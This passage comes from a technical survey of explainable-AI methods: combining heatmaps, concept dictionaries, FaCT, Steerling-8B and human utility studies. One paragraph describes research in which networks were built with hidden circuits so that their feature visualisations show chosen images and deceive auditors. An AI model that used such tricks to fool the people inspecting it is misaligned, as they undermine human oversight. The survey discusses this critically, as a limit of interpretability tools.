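where $\phi(x)$ is the heatmap, $f$ the class score and $I$ a random change to the picture. The term $I^{\top}\phi(x)$ is the fall in score that the heatmap predicts, and the rest is the fall that actually occurs. They prove the same identity for this measure, with a weight for each method. The weights can't be negative and have to add up to 1.

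Decker and colleagues then chose the weights separately for each picture to minimise infidelity on 50 random changes to it. This is a quadratic problem with a single minimum, which a standard solver can find. They combined seven attribution methods on ImageNet pictures and measured infidelity on 200 new changes.

| Network | Best single method (lower is better) | Plain average | Optimised weights |
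|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average was worse than the best single method on all five networks, sometimes only slightly, while optimised weights beat the best single method by 7% to 13%. Some of this gain probably comes from choosing a suitable method for each picture rather than from merging methods. A method's weight could be close to 0 for one picture and close to 1 for another, whereas the "best single method" in the table is the same for every picture. Using the 50 changes to pick one method per picture would give a tougher comparison.

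The gain from merging heatmaps also depends on which test of faithfulness is used. On a ResNet18, Decker and colleagues removed the 10% of pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and recorded the change in the network's confidence. Weights optimised for low infidelity scored −2.66, worse than the best single method's −3.09. Weights optimised for both low infidelity and stability under small changes to the picture scored −3.30, better than any single method.

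Optimised weights can't remove a shared bias either. Because they are non-negative and add up to 1, the merged score always lies between the lowest and highest estimates. If estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 are both too high, the merged score can't fall below 0.7. Likewise, if every method highlights edges that the network ignores, the merged heatmap will too. Decker and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend combining methods that differ from one another.

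### What a second method adds

Before merging two methods, it is worth checking whether each finds something the other misses. Massi (2026) names this as an aim in *IMEX* and provides data for such a check. IMEX removes one feature at a time and scores it by its share of the total change in the prediction. Massi compared it with INVASE, which trains a neural network to select the important variables for each case. The comparison used three artificial tables with known relationships, such as a link between household size and spending on promotions.

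Massi converted the scores to yes-or-no answers and checked them against the known relationships. In the published tables, which cover 12 prediction targets, both methods gave 13 feature-target pairs a score above zero. IMEX alone did so for another 17 pairs, and INVASE alone for none. Keeping every pair found by either method would therefore give the same list as IMEX alone.

INVASE may still be useful alongside IMEX, because it scored higher on 12 of the 13 pairs that both found. A combination could use IMEX to find candidates and INVASE to identify the cases where they matter. Massi suggests that the methods may be complementary but doesn't test any combination of them.

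### Agreement as a sign of trust

Agreement between explanations can be measured without knowing the true answer, but some methods are almost bound to agree. Sarpong and Commey note, for example, that a version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input on ReLU networks without bias terms, so their agreement there is not independent evidence.

Developers can also train a model so that different explanations of it agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to control during training. High agreement on such a model may only show that this training worked. Methods that agree can also all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns.

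In the pilot study *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement can at least identify reliable predictions. They trained six classifiers to distinguish two malaria parasites, *Plasmodium falciparum* and *Plasmodium vivax*, and averaged the classifiers' outputs. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP for 2,847 small crops from 250 blood smears.

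A method "supported" the prediction if the top 25% of pixels in its heatmap overlapped enough with a box that annotators had drawn around the parasite. The shared area had to be at least half of the total area that the pixels and the box covered together.

| Supporting methods | Crops | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 251 | 73.8% |
| One | 612 | 81.0% |
| Two | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| Three | 712 | 89.5% |

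Accuracy rose steadily as more methods gave support, but it also depended on which methods they were. When only LIME and SHAP gave support, accuracy was 78.8%, lower than the 81.0% for a single supporting method.

In this study, a heatmap supports a prediction by overlapping the box, so two heatmaps can support the same prediction without overlapping each other. If the box covers half the crop, for example, one heatmap could highlight the box's left half and another its right half. The actual heatmaps overlapped moderately, and their shared area averaged 58% of their combined area.

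Box size also affects the result, because a heatmap that keeps exactly a quarter of the crop can pass the test only if the box covers between 12.5% and 50% of the crop. Part of the pattern could therefore reflect how large the parasite appears. It is also unclear how a heatmap could support a prediction for the 412 background crops that contain no parasite.

The accuracies in the table cover all the crops, including 1,708 that the classifiers were trained on. Bitew and colleagues analysed 60 test images separately. Predictions supported by at least two methods were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 11.8. The gaps for each species and their intervals are identical to those for the full set. This is surprising for a sample a quarter of the size and needs an independent check.

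If the result holds, counting supporting methods could help decide which predictions a person should review. The classifier's confidence alone ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one 81.2% of the time, and adding the number of supporting methods raised this to 83.6%. But the count requires a box around the parasite, and new blood smears don't come with one. A clinic would have to use a detector's box, which can also be wrong.

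None of this shows that the heatmaps correctly show what the classifier relies on. A large, well-stained parasite is easy to classify, and even a heatmap that only traces edges can easily highlight it. A clear picture would then lead to both a correct answer and supporting heatmaps from all three methods. If a stain misled the classifier, a faithful heatmap would highlight the stain and count as unsupportive. Testing the heatmaps would require changing the highlighted pixels and measuring the effect on the classifier.

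### Heatmaps, vectors and pictures

Attribution, concept extraction and feature visualisation produce heatmaps, vectors and pictures, which can't be averaged because they share no unit. To tell whether an attribution score of 0.5 on a dog's ear agrees with a generated image of drooping shapes, a researcher first has to derive a prediction from each.

One way to compare explanations is to have people predict the model's output with the help of each one, then score each explanation by the percentage of correct predictions. The score also depends on the people, who may misunderstand a good explanation or already know the answer. They can also predict well for the wrong reason. If almost every Labrador in the test photographs stands on grass, an explanation based on grass will help people predict correctly even if the network uses the ears.

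Predicting the effect of an intervention avoids this problem, because the experimenter can remove the grass and leave the dog. Suppose that covering the ears lowers the Labrador logit by 3. A heatmap whose ear pixels add up to 2.5 has a squared error of 0.25, and a concept score of 4 for "hanging ear" has a squared error of 1. Although both errors are in the same unit, this test favours the heatmap, because the concept score estimates the effect of removing the concept from a layer, which covering pixels doesn't do exactly. Deleting the concept from the layer would favour the concept score for the same reason. A feature visualisation doesn't give a number, so a person has to turn it into a prediction. "Activation Atlas" tested such a prediction by pasting a baseball onto a picture of a whale.

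Having readers predict a network's outputs from an explanation tests how useful the explanation is to that particular group, while using it to predict the effects of interventions tests how faithful it is to the network. A comparison between kinds of explanation should include interventions that suit each kind, because otherwise the choice of intervention may determine which kind scores best.

A third candidate is a common mathematical description. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution as a function that divides responsibility for an output $f(x)$ among a set of items, which can be parts of the input, training examples or components of the network such as neurons. The same three techniques recur across all three kinds of item.

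| Technique | Parts of the input | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change an item | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Causal tracing |
| Use gradients | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

For example, TracIn adds up products of gradients over the course of training, much as integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline. COAR predicts the effect of removing several components by adding their individual scores, much as LIME does for parts of an input. Zhang and colleagues also point out that one can test all three types of attribution by removing the highest-scoring items and measuring the effect.

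This account makes methods easier to compare, but it doesn't make their scores interchangeable. A pixel and a training photograph can both score 0.5 without being equally important, because removing a pixel and retraining without a photograph are different experiments. The account also leaves out feature visualisation, which doesn't divide an output among anything, and methods using sparse autoencoders, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge fall outside their three techniques. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work how to use the types of attribution together and when these would support or contradict one another.

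CRP connects pixels and channels more closely because it splits a heatmap by channel. Its scores form a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each channel. In a network without bias terms, the row totals and the column totals both add up to the logit. If a heatmap and a channel ranking computed this way have different totals, at least one contains a mistake. The top pixel and the top channel can't contradict each other, because the first comes from comparing rows and the second from comparing columns.

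### From a prediction to parts of training images

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine attribution to training examples with attribution to pixels. The result shows which parts of which training images most influenced a prediction. For a training image $x$ and a test image $x'$, they first calculate

$$S(x,x')=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x),\,\nabla_\theta L(x')\big),$$

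where $L$ is the network's loss on an image and $\theta$ its weights. If the two gradients point in the same direction, a training step that reduces the loss on $x$ should also reduce it on $x'$. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of $x$ then gives a heatmap of the training image. This heatmap depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlighted the person when the test image was labelled "person" and the dog when it was labelled "dog".

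The researchers tested the heatmaps on 1,000 pairs of small CIFAR-10 images. For each pair, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the training image, replaced the rest with an average value, took one training step and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage was statistically clear up to 60% of the pixels. An ordinary heatmap of the training image would be a stronger baseline than random pixels, because it would also tend to highlight the object. Without that comparison, the test supports the method but doesn't show what the link to the test image adds.

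Bacha and George also trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to identify sheep by the square and often labelled sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in the test picture, while the new method highlighted the red square in an influential training picture.

The two heatmaps differ because Grad-CAM can only highlight what is in the test picture, which doesn't contain the square, while the training heatmap shows what the network had learned to rely on. When Bacha and George increased the share of training pictures with the square, accuracy on sheep fell and the square became more prominent in the training heatmaps.

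## How errors pass from one method to the next

A pipeline such as Lens runs its methods in sequence, and each step takes the previous step's output as given. An early mistake can therefore pass through every later step and reach the reader. When methods run in parallel on the same question, averaging their results can cancel their errors.

Suppose a dictionary has merged hanging ears and grass into one concept because they occur together in most Labrador photographs. Each unit of the concept adds 1 to an ear activation and 1 to a grass activation, which have weights of 3 and 0 in the Labrador logit. If a photograph contains 2 units of the concept, the concept's contribution is correctly calculated as 2 × (3 + 0) = 6. The concept's heatmap highlights the ears and the lawn, and its generated image shows drooping shapes on a green texture. Both show the merged concept accurately, but a reader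 who sees them beside the score will probably conclude that the network relies on grass, even though grass added nothing to the score.

### The part of the score that no concept explains

A dictionary can also leave things out. Let $a$ be the real activations, $\hat a$ the rebuilt ones and $g$ the rest of the network. The class score is

$$g(a)=g(\hat a)+\big[g(a)-g(\hat a)\big],$$

and concept importance divides up only the first term. Suppose the score is 10 on the real activations and 7 on the rebuilt ones, and three concepts share the 7.

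| | Contribution | Share of the rebuilt score | Share of the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging ear | 4 | 57% | 40% |
| Muzzle | 2 | 29% | 20% |
| Fur | 1 | 14% | 10% |
| No concept | 3 | not shown | 30% |

A bar chart of the middle column adds up to 100% and hides the missing 3 points. Multiplying every contribution by 10/7 would bring the total to 10, but it would assume that the missing 3 points are split among the concepts in the same proportions as the other 7. All 3 might instead come from a dog collar that the dictionary missed, in which case the collar would matter more than the muzzle. The gap can also be negative. If the score on the rebuilt activations were 12, the concepts would account for 2 points more than the network's actual score.

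The usual reconstruction error doesn't measure this gap, because it weights all channels equally, while the class score depends on some channels more than others. For example, a layer with two channels, activations of (10, 1) and class weights of (0.5, 5) gives a score of 5 + 5 = 10.

| Rebuilt activations | Squared error, relative to the squared length | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.4) | 0.4% | 7 |
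| (5, 1.5) | 25% | 10 |

The first reconstruction is almost perfect but loses 30% of the score, while the second is poor but loses none. A more direct check is to run the network on the rebuilt activations and compare the resulting score with the original score for each image. Concept deletion tests can't reveal a difference between these scores because they start from the rebuilt one.

In earlier layers, the missing part may not have a fixed effect on the score. Suppose the score is an ear activation of 5 multiplied by a muzzle activation of 2, and the dictionary reconstructs the muzzle activation as 1.4. Restoring the missing 0.6 adds 3 points if the ear is present and nothing if the ear has been deleted. The effect of error nodes in language-model circuits can likewise change when other nodes change.

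### Checks against random networks and dictionaries

A dictionary can also contain concepts that look meaningful without reflecting anything the network learned. One way to check is to compare it with a dictionary trained on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 using sparse autoencoders on language models, and the features from the random models scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models.

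A 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues used random autoencoders as baselines. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that these baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing checks whether a few features are enough to detect a known property. Causal editing changes features and checks whether the model's output changes as intended.

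With thousands of directions to choose from, a few may fit a given property by chance, and both tests let the experimenter search for them. The results show that success on these tests isn't enough to establish that a dictionary has found the network's own variables, though trained dictionaries may still be better than random ones in some respects. Later steps may not reveal the problem, because an attribution method can correctly score a random direction and feature visualisation can find an image that activates it. Dictionaries that change from one training run to the next also raise doubt about whether they have found the network's own variables.

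In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods by randomising a network's weights, starting with the layer nearest the output. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation kept producing much the same outlines. The results were the same for a network trained on shuffled labels. In a concept pipeline, a method with this fault could draw a neat outline for any concept and make the concept look like an object part.

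Weight-randomisation checks are still influential. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites them as a reason to doubt concept heatmaps added after training. But they are more useful for ruling methods out than for ranking the rest. A method that turned the network's weights into random dots would pass, because its output would change completely when the weights changed. Conversely, an accurate heatmap may keep some of the object's outline after the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still detect edges.

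### Feature visualisations that show something else

Feature visualisation has a different weakness, because it describes a unit by the input that activates it most. Suppose a unit responds to dogs in photographs with activations of up to 8, but an artificial pattern that never occurs in photographs raises its activation to 100. The generated image will show that pattern and may contain nothing that resembles a dog. The image correctly shows what maximises the unit's activation, but it is misleading about what the unit does in practice.

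In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) built networks that classify photographs as before but whose feature visualisations show pictures the researchers chose in advance. They did this by adding circuits that behave normally on natural images but take over when the input looks like an image partway through optimisation. Someone could use such a network to deceive an auditor who relies on feature visualisation.

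They also proved that this kind of failure isn't limited to their construction. Two functions can reach their maximum on the same image and differ on every other one, so the image alone can't determine how a unit behaves elsewhere. The image is enough only if we already know that the unit belongs to a very restricted class of functions, such as linear ones, and neural networks in general don't belong to such a class.

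The proof concerns what feature visualisation can guarantee and doesn't show that most generated images are misleading. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain a circuit designed to deceive. However, Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process generated images differently from natural ones through much of their depth. Hamblin and colleagues measured low correlations for ordinary feature visualisations, which also suggests such a difference. MACO's more natural images may reduce the problem, but they can still contain patterns that no photograph does.

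### When a second method exposes the fault

A second method can expose the first one's mistake only if it would probably give a different result when the first is wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that the network uses a certain concept. If it does, the concept's top examples look coherent 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, they look coherent 85% of the time. Coherent examples then raise the probability only from 50% to 51.4%. Now suppose that deleting the concept changes the class score as predicted 80% of the time if the network uses it, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Passing this test would raise the probability from 50% to 88.9%. (These figures are invented.)

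As with the images and crops on the Lens page, agreement between top examples, a generated image and a name is weak evidence, because all three describe the same direction. Readers may still feel that three methods have confirmed the concept, so the additional methods can hide an error in the dictionary by making a wrong explanation more convincing.

When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from an early layer of an image classifier, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions. They traced the collapse to a small set of concepts that were active on every image, which they think represent average activations. A gallery of top examples wouldn't have revealed that these concepts were always active, because it shows only where a concept is strongest. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts, the sudden collapse disappeared.

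Real examples can likewise reveal that a feature visualisation is misleading. For the unit with the artificial pattern, the photographs that activate it most would show dogs, but the generated image wouldn't. From this disagreement, the user can conclude that one image can't describe the unit, but not which picture to believe.

### FaCT and sums that are exact

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues respond to these problems by changing the network itself. Their model, FaCT, is an image classifier with concepts built into its calculation, so no one has to estimate their contributions afterwards. It combines sparse autoencoders with B-cos layers, an alternative to ordinary network layers.

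A B-cos unit has a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1 and no added constant. For an input $x$, its output is

$$(\hat w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1}=\sum_i \tilde w_i(x)\,x_i,\qquad \tilde w_i(x)=\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{B-1}\hat w_i .$$

The cosine reduces the output when the input and the weights point in different directions. On the right-hand side, the output is still a weighted sum of the inputs, but the weights depend on the input. Here are three cases for $B=2$ and $\hat w=(0.6, 0.8)$.

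| Input | $\hat w\cdot x$ | Cosine | Output | Contributions of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 and 3.2 |
| (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.96 | 4.608 | 2.304 and 2.304 |
| (4, 0) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.44 | 1.44 and 0 |

For any one picture, each layer thus acts as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices gives each pixel's exact contribution to the output. FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers and passes only the rebuilt activations on. The autoencoder also has no added constants. Its ReLU fits the scheme because it multiplies each value by either 1 or 0. Two sums then hold exactly:

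$$\text{logit}=\sum_k \text{contribution of concept } k,\qquad \text{activation of concept } k=\sum_p \text{contribution of pixel } p .$$

In one picture, a yellow colour concept supplied 4.3% of FaCT's "school bus" logit. The same calculation works between layers. An early "curve" concept supplied 2.9% of a later "wheel" concept. The concepts also apply to all classes. When FaCT mistook basketball for volleyball, the breakdown showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both logits.

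In the earlier example with scores of 10 and 7, FaCT would leave no unexplained 3 points, because its own score would be 7. The reconstruction error instead changes the model's behaviour, so its effect can be measured in the accuracy, which fell by less than 3% on ImageNet compared with the same B-cos networks without autoencoders. The researchers tested two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, keeping their trained weights fixed. The autoencoders, with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image in one of the convolutional networks.

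Contributions that sum exactly to the output may not predict the effect of removing a concept. In the table above, the second input contributes 2.304 to the output for (4, 3). Setting that input to zero lowers the output by 3.168, from 4.608 to 1.44, because the weight on the first input also changes. FaCT's contributions therefore divide up the current score correctly but only approximate how the score would change if a concept were absent.

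In a concept deletion test on 400 images, the logit and the accuracy fell faster when the researchers removed concepts in order of FaCT's contributions than in order of gradients or Sobol indices. The comparison with Sobol indices is somewhat unfair because the researchers estimated them with 4 sets of random samples, while CRAFT had used 32. They used fewer because there were so many concepts that even a coarse estimate needed more than 32,000 runs per image.

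### Measuring whether FaCT's concepts are consistent

Exact contributions would be of little use if the concepts themselves were incoherent. To test this, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C²-score, which measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. It relies on the features that DINOv2 computes for each part of a picture:

1. For each image $I$, average the DINOv2 features over all pixels, with the concept's heatmap as weights. Call the result $E(I)$.
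2. Compare the results for pairs of different images, giving more weight to images where the concept's activation $S_I$ is strong (the activations add up to 1 over all images).
3. Subtract the result for a "concept" with random heatmaps.

For a single concept, this gives

$$\sum_{I\neq J}S_I\,S_J\cos\big(E(I),E(J)\big)-C_{\text{random}} ,$$

and the C²-score is the average over all concepts. The subtraction matters when a method extracts concepts separately for each class, since pictures of one class are similar anyway. The random value was 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class. A concept confined to Labradors with a raw value of 0.60 would therefore score only 0.20, while a concept shared by many classes with a raw value of 0.45 would score almost 0.45.

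In one comparison, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, while the individual channels of a B-cos network scored 0.09. FaCT's concepts also scored higher than those from CRAFT and CRP, but the researchers had extracted the CRAFT and CRP concepts from ordinary networks, so the difference may be partly due to the networks.

The metric depends on DINOv2, another opaque network, so a pattern that the classifier recognises reliably but DINOv2 doesn't would score badly. A tool that sharpens DINOv2's features also made a point on a broom resemble points in unrelated pictures. The researchers subtracted the average feature over the dataset to correct this error, which would otherwise have passed into the score.

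### What volunteers thought of the concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate concepts from 1 to 5 for interpretability and consistency. The test covered 200 FaCT concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 B-cos channels. Volunteers saw each concept as the ten images that activated it most strongly, with or without heatmaps, and nobody saw both versions.

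The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the channels. For the late layer, every volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the concepts' consistency scores, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7. These correlations support the C²-score as a measure of what people find coherent, but they aren't evidence that the network uses the concepts. That evidence has to come from the exact sums.

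Adding heatmaps raised the ratings of early concepts by about 0.5 points on average. Some gained much more, such as one for backgrounds (3 points) and one for upward curves (2.5 points). The published chart probably exaggerates this effect because it includes only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. With 38 volunteers in ten groups, about four people rated each version, so some concepts would have received low ratings by chance and scored higher with a new group even without heatmaps.

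FaCT's guarantee also doesn't cover the names given to concepts. The researchers had identified one concept as limbs, but the best of three labels suggested by an automatic method was "flexible". They acknowledge that some concepts remain uninterpretable, and that it is an open question whether a model without such concepts could perform as well.

### Steerling and three explanations of one output

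Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from Guide Labs, applies the same idea to text. It links each passage it writes to words in the prompt, to concepts and to training data. Unlike most language models, it learns by filling in hidden words and can fill in several at once.

Just before the final layer, Steerling splits its internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon .$$

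The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of known concepts. An automatic annotation system had labelled the training text with more than 33,000 of these, and the model learned to detect them. The second part, $\hat u$, is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model learned without these labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains. Since the final layer is linear, the score of any output word splits into the same three parts. For example, a score of 10 might consist of 4 from known concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual.

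Steerling thus reports the unexplained part instead of removing it as FaCT does. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving out this residual, but performance dropped enough that they kept it. Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concepts were random, so the exact sum is informative only when the residual is small. To keep it small, they randomly switched it off during training and trained the unknown concepts to account for whatever the known ones missed.

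In the finished model, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. This figure includes the unknown concepts, which a reader can't interpret without further work. In the example above, the equivalent figure would be 90%, although only 40% of the score comes from named concepts.

Steerling's linear final layer gives it an advantage over FaCT. Removing a concept that contributes 4, with everything else fixed, lowers the score by exactly 4. But this is only true of changes made at the split. When the researchers changed the earlier layers of a late checkpoint to push it towards chosen concepts, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the change. They traced this to the model not having been trained with such changes, and added training that included them. In a shorter trial, this raised the combined score for expressing the concept and writing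 fluently from 1.088 to 1.189 out of 2.

### What a name and a source can't guarantee

Madsen and colleagues separate causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires that the scored variables take part in the calculation, that their scores predict the effects of changing them, and that those changes are of a kind that occurred in training. Semantic faithfulness requires that the names describe the variables correctly and that the named and unnamed concepts account for enough of the output. For example, a concept named "sports" could also carry information about gender. Its contribution would still be exact, but its name would leave out part of the reason for the output.

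In the last third of the main training run, the known and unknown concepts began to encode overlapping information. The contributions still added up exactly, but the division between known and unknown had become less meaningful. The researchers revised the training objective to keep the two groups of concepts separate. A language model then compared the names of the finished model's concepts with the words they promote, and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5.

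Steerling scores the words in the prompt with integrated gradients, starting from the symbol that stands for a hidden word. This is a better baseline than an arbitrary blank because the model has learned to treat the symbol as missing information. However, the path from the symbol to the real word passes through blends of the two. Each position in training held either the symbol or a word, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as one of states the model was trained on. Replacing the word outright would stay closer to the training data. The scores also link the prompt directly to the output, so they don't show which words activated a concept, whereas FaCT can trace each concept to its pixels.

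The link to training data is the weakest of the three. Steerling retrieves passages whose representations resemble its output, and the researchers say that it doesn't estimate which passages caused the output. They argue that such similarity is meaningful by construction if the comparison uses the model's own representations. But the searchable index contains representations from a different model, and a separately trained network translates between the two. The search found the original among the top ten results 96.8% of the time in a test with passages from the index itself, but this test didn't check the translation. A retrieved passage may share a topic with Steerling's answer even though the model learned the answer from a different passage.

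## Tests of combined explanations with people

The contributions in an explanation can add up exactly to the network's output without helping anyone predict what the network will do. Experimenters test whether an explanation helps by giving it to people with a task, usually predicting the network's answers on new pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines an explanation's utility as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. It defines debugging utility the same way, using the probability of fixing an error. Both measures compare only two conditions, but judging a combination of two methods requires four (neither method, each method alone, and both together).

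### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for what is now known as the utility benchmark. Participants studied pictures together with a classifier's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap for each picture. They tried to work out the rules behind the answers, then predicted the classifier's answers on new pictures, over three sessions. There were three classifiers:

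- **Husky or wolf** has a bias for participants to discover.
- **Leaves** separates plants by features that untrained people find hard to see.
- **Foxes** separates red foxes from kit foxes, with complicated mistakes to understand.

In this benchmark, utility is a group's average accuracy over the three sessions divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit. The heatmaps' usefulness varied widely between the three tasks. Colin, Fel and colleagues concluded that people also needed explanations with a different kind of information, because better heatmaps would not be enough.

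Fel, Picard and colleagues used the same protocol to test CRAFT, their method for extracting concepts by non-negative factorisation. One group saw only the concepts, while another also saw concept attribution maps, which mark where each concept occurs in a picture. The table gives each group's average accuracy in per cent, with its utility in brackets.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
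|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 (1) | 75.2 (1) | 59.9 (1) |
| Control | 58.6 (0.95) | 76.7 (1.02) | 56.1 (0.94) |
| Plain gradients | 65.6 (1.06) | 84.8 (1.13) | 60.0 (1.00) |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 (1.15) | 83.4 (1.11) | 58.7 (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 (1.20) | 85.0 (1.13) | 55.6 (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 (1.34) | 82.6 (1.10) | 53.7 (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 74.9 (1.22) | 82.6 (1.10) | 55.4 (0.92) |
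| Gradient times input | 65.7 (1.06) | 79.6 (1.05) | 56.7 (0.95) |
| ACE, concepts only | 71.0 (1.15) | 78.6 (1.05) | 47.0 (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 (1.38) | 84.6 (1.12) | 52.8 (0.88) |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5 (1.53) | 86.1 (1.15) | 52.2 (0.87) |

Fel, Picard and colleagues report that CRAFT helped significantly on the first two tasks. On the leaves, it improved accuracy by 10.9 points over no explanation but by only 1.1 points over SmoothGrad, so an ordinary heatmap gave most of the same benefit. On the foxes, none of the explanations clearly helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. In his thesis, Fel similarly finds heatmaps sufficient for exposing biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

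Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the maps, which added 9.6 points for huskies and wolves and 1.5 for leaves, but took away 0.6 for foxes. The table has no margins of error, but the control row gives a rough idea of the noise. Its scores should be close to those with no explanation, but differ by 3.0, 1.6 and 3.8 points. The effect of the maps is much larger than these differences only for huskies and wolves.

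The session results suggest that the maps may sometimes help people learn faster without changing how much they learn in the end. On the leaves, the group with maps led by 7.4 points in the first session and 1.1 in the second, but trailed by 3.9 in the third. On huskies and wolves, it led in all three sessions, by 8.2, 10.3 and 10.4 points.

A full two-by-two comparison would also need a group that saw the concept maps without the concepts. The Grad-CAM group is the nearest substitute, because CRAFT also uses Grad-CAM to draw its maps. Grad-CAM's ordinary heatmap explains the class score rather than a concept, so the comparison is only approximate.

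| Accuracy in per cent | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Grad-CAM alone | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Concepts alone | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| Both, if gains add up in points | 105.7 | 92.0 | 46.5 |
| Both, if gains add up in log-odds | 94.3 | 89.6 | 46.4 |
| Concepts and maps, observed | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

For huskies and wolves, adding the separate gains from concepts and heatmaps in percentage points gives an accuracy above 100%, so synergy could not have appeared on that scale. In log-odds, the combined gain was almost exactly the sum of the separate gains. Concepts and heatmaps were therefore complementary on this task, with no sign of synergy. For the leaves, the combined gain was smaller than the sum on both scales, which would be expected if people learned much the same thing from heatmaps and concepts.

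The results for foxes show how the size of an interaction can mislead. The observed accuracy is 5.7 points above the additive prediction, which would count as synergy by the usual formula. But each explanation alone lowered accuracy, and people who had both still did worse than people who had neither. The interaction means only that the combined harm was smaller than the sum of the two separate harms, and even that is doubtful because the differences are so close to the noise.

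### Generated images with and without a mask

MACO generates feature visualisations with wave magnitudes typical of natural images, and can add a mask that fades out regions with low attribution. Fel, Boissin and colleagues tested it on 174 people, using a procedure from an earlier study. Participants saw images generated for one of a network's output units, then two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part hidden by a square. They had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more strongly. Someone who understands from the images that a unit responds to a dog's ears should choose the copy that still shows the ears.

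One group saw MACO's images with the mask, a second saw them without it, a third saw images from the older Fourier method, and a fourth saw no images. Everyone answered questions about VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Both MACO groups made significantly more correct choices than the group that saw the Fourier images. There was no significant difference between the Fourier images and no images, or between MACO with and without the mask. The vision transformer was harder to understand than the other two networks.

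The researchers conclude that MACO helps people understand deep networks and that the older method doesn't. The first conclusion is likely true, although showing that MACO images help more than the older ones doesn't quite show that they help more than no images. A null result doesn't justify the second conclusion, nor would it justify claiming that the mask is useless.

Splitting 174 people into four groups gives about 43 per group. Suppose individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points (an invented figure). The difference between two group averages then has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and must be about 5 points or more to be statistically significant. If the mask really improved accuracy by 3 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the improvement about four times in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 250 people per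 group.

A confidence interval is more informative here than "not significant". If the mask group had scored 1 point higher under the same assumptions, the 95% interval would run from −4 to +6 points. These data would be compatible with a mask that is useless, slightly harmful, or more helpful than many published explanation methods. To show that the mask has no useful effect, researchers would first have to decide the smallest effect that would matter, then obtain an interval that excludes effects of that size or larger.

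The result also applies only to output units. Their images show whole classes, which people may recognise even in heavy clutter. The mask might matter more for a hidden unit that responds to a texture.

The study did not test the mask alone, which would be meaningless without an image to cover. It did include the useful comparison, between the image with the mask and the image without it.

### Natural examples as the method to beat

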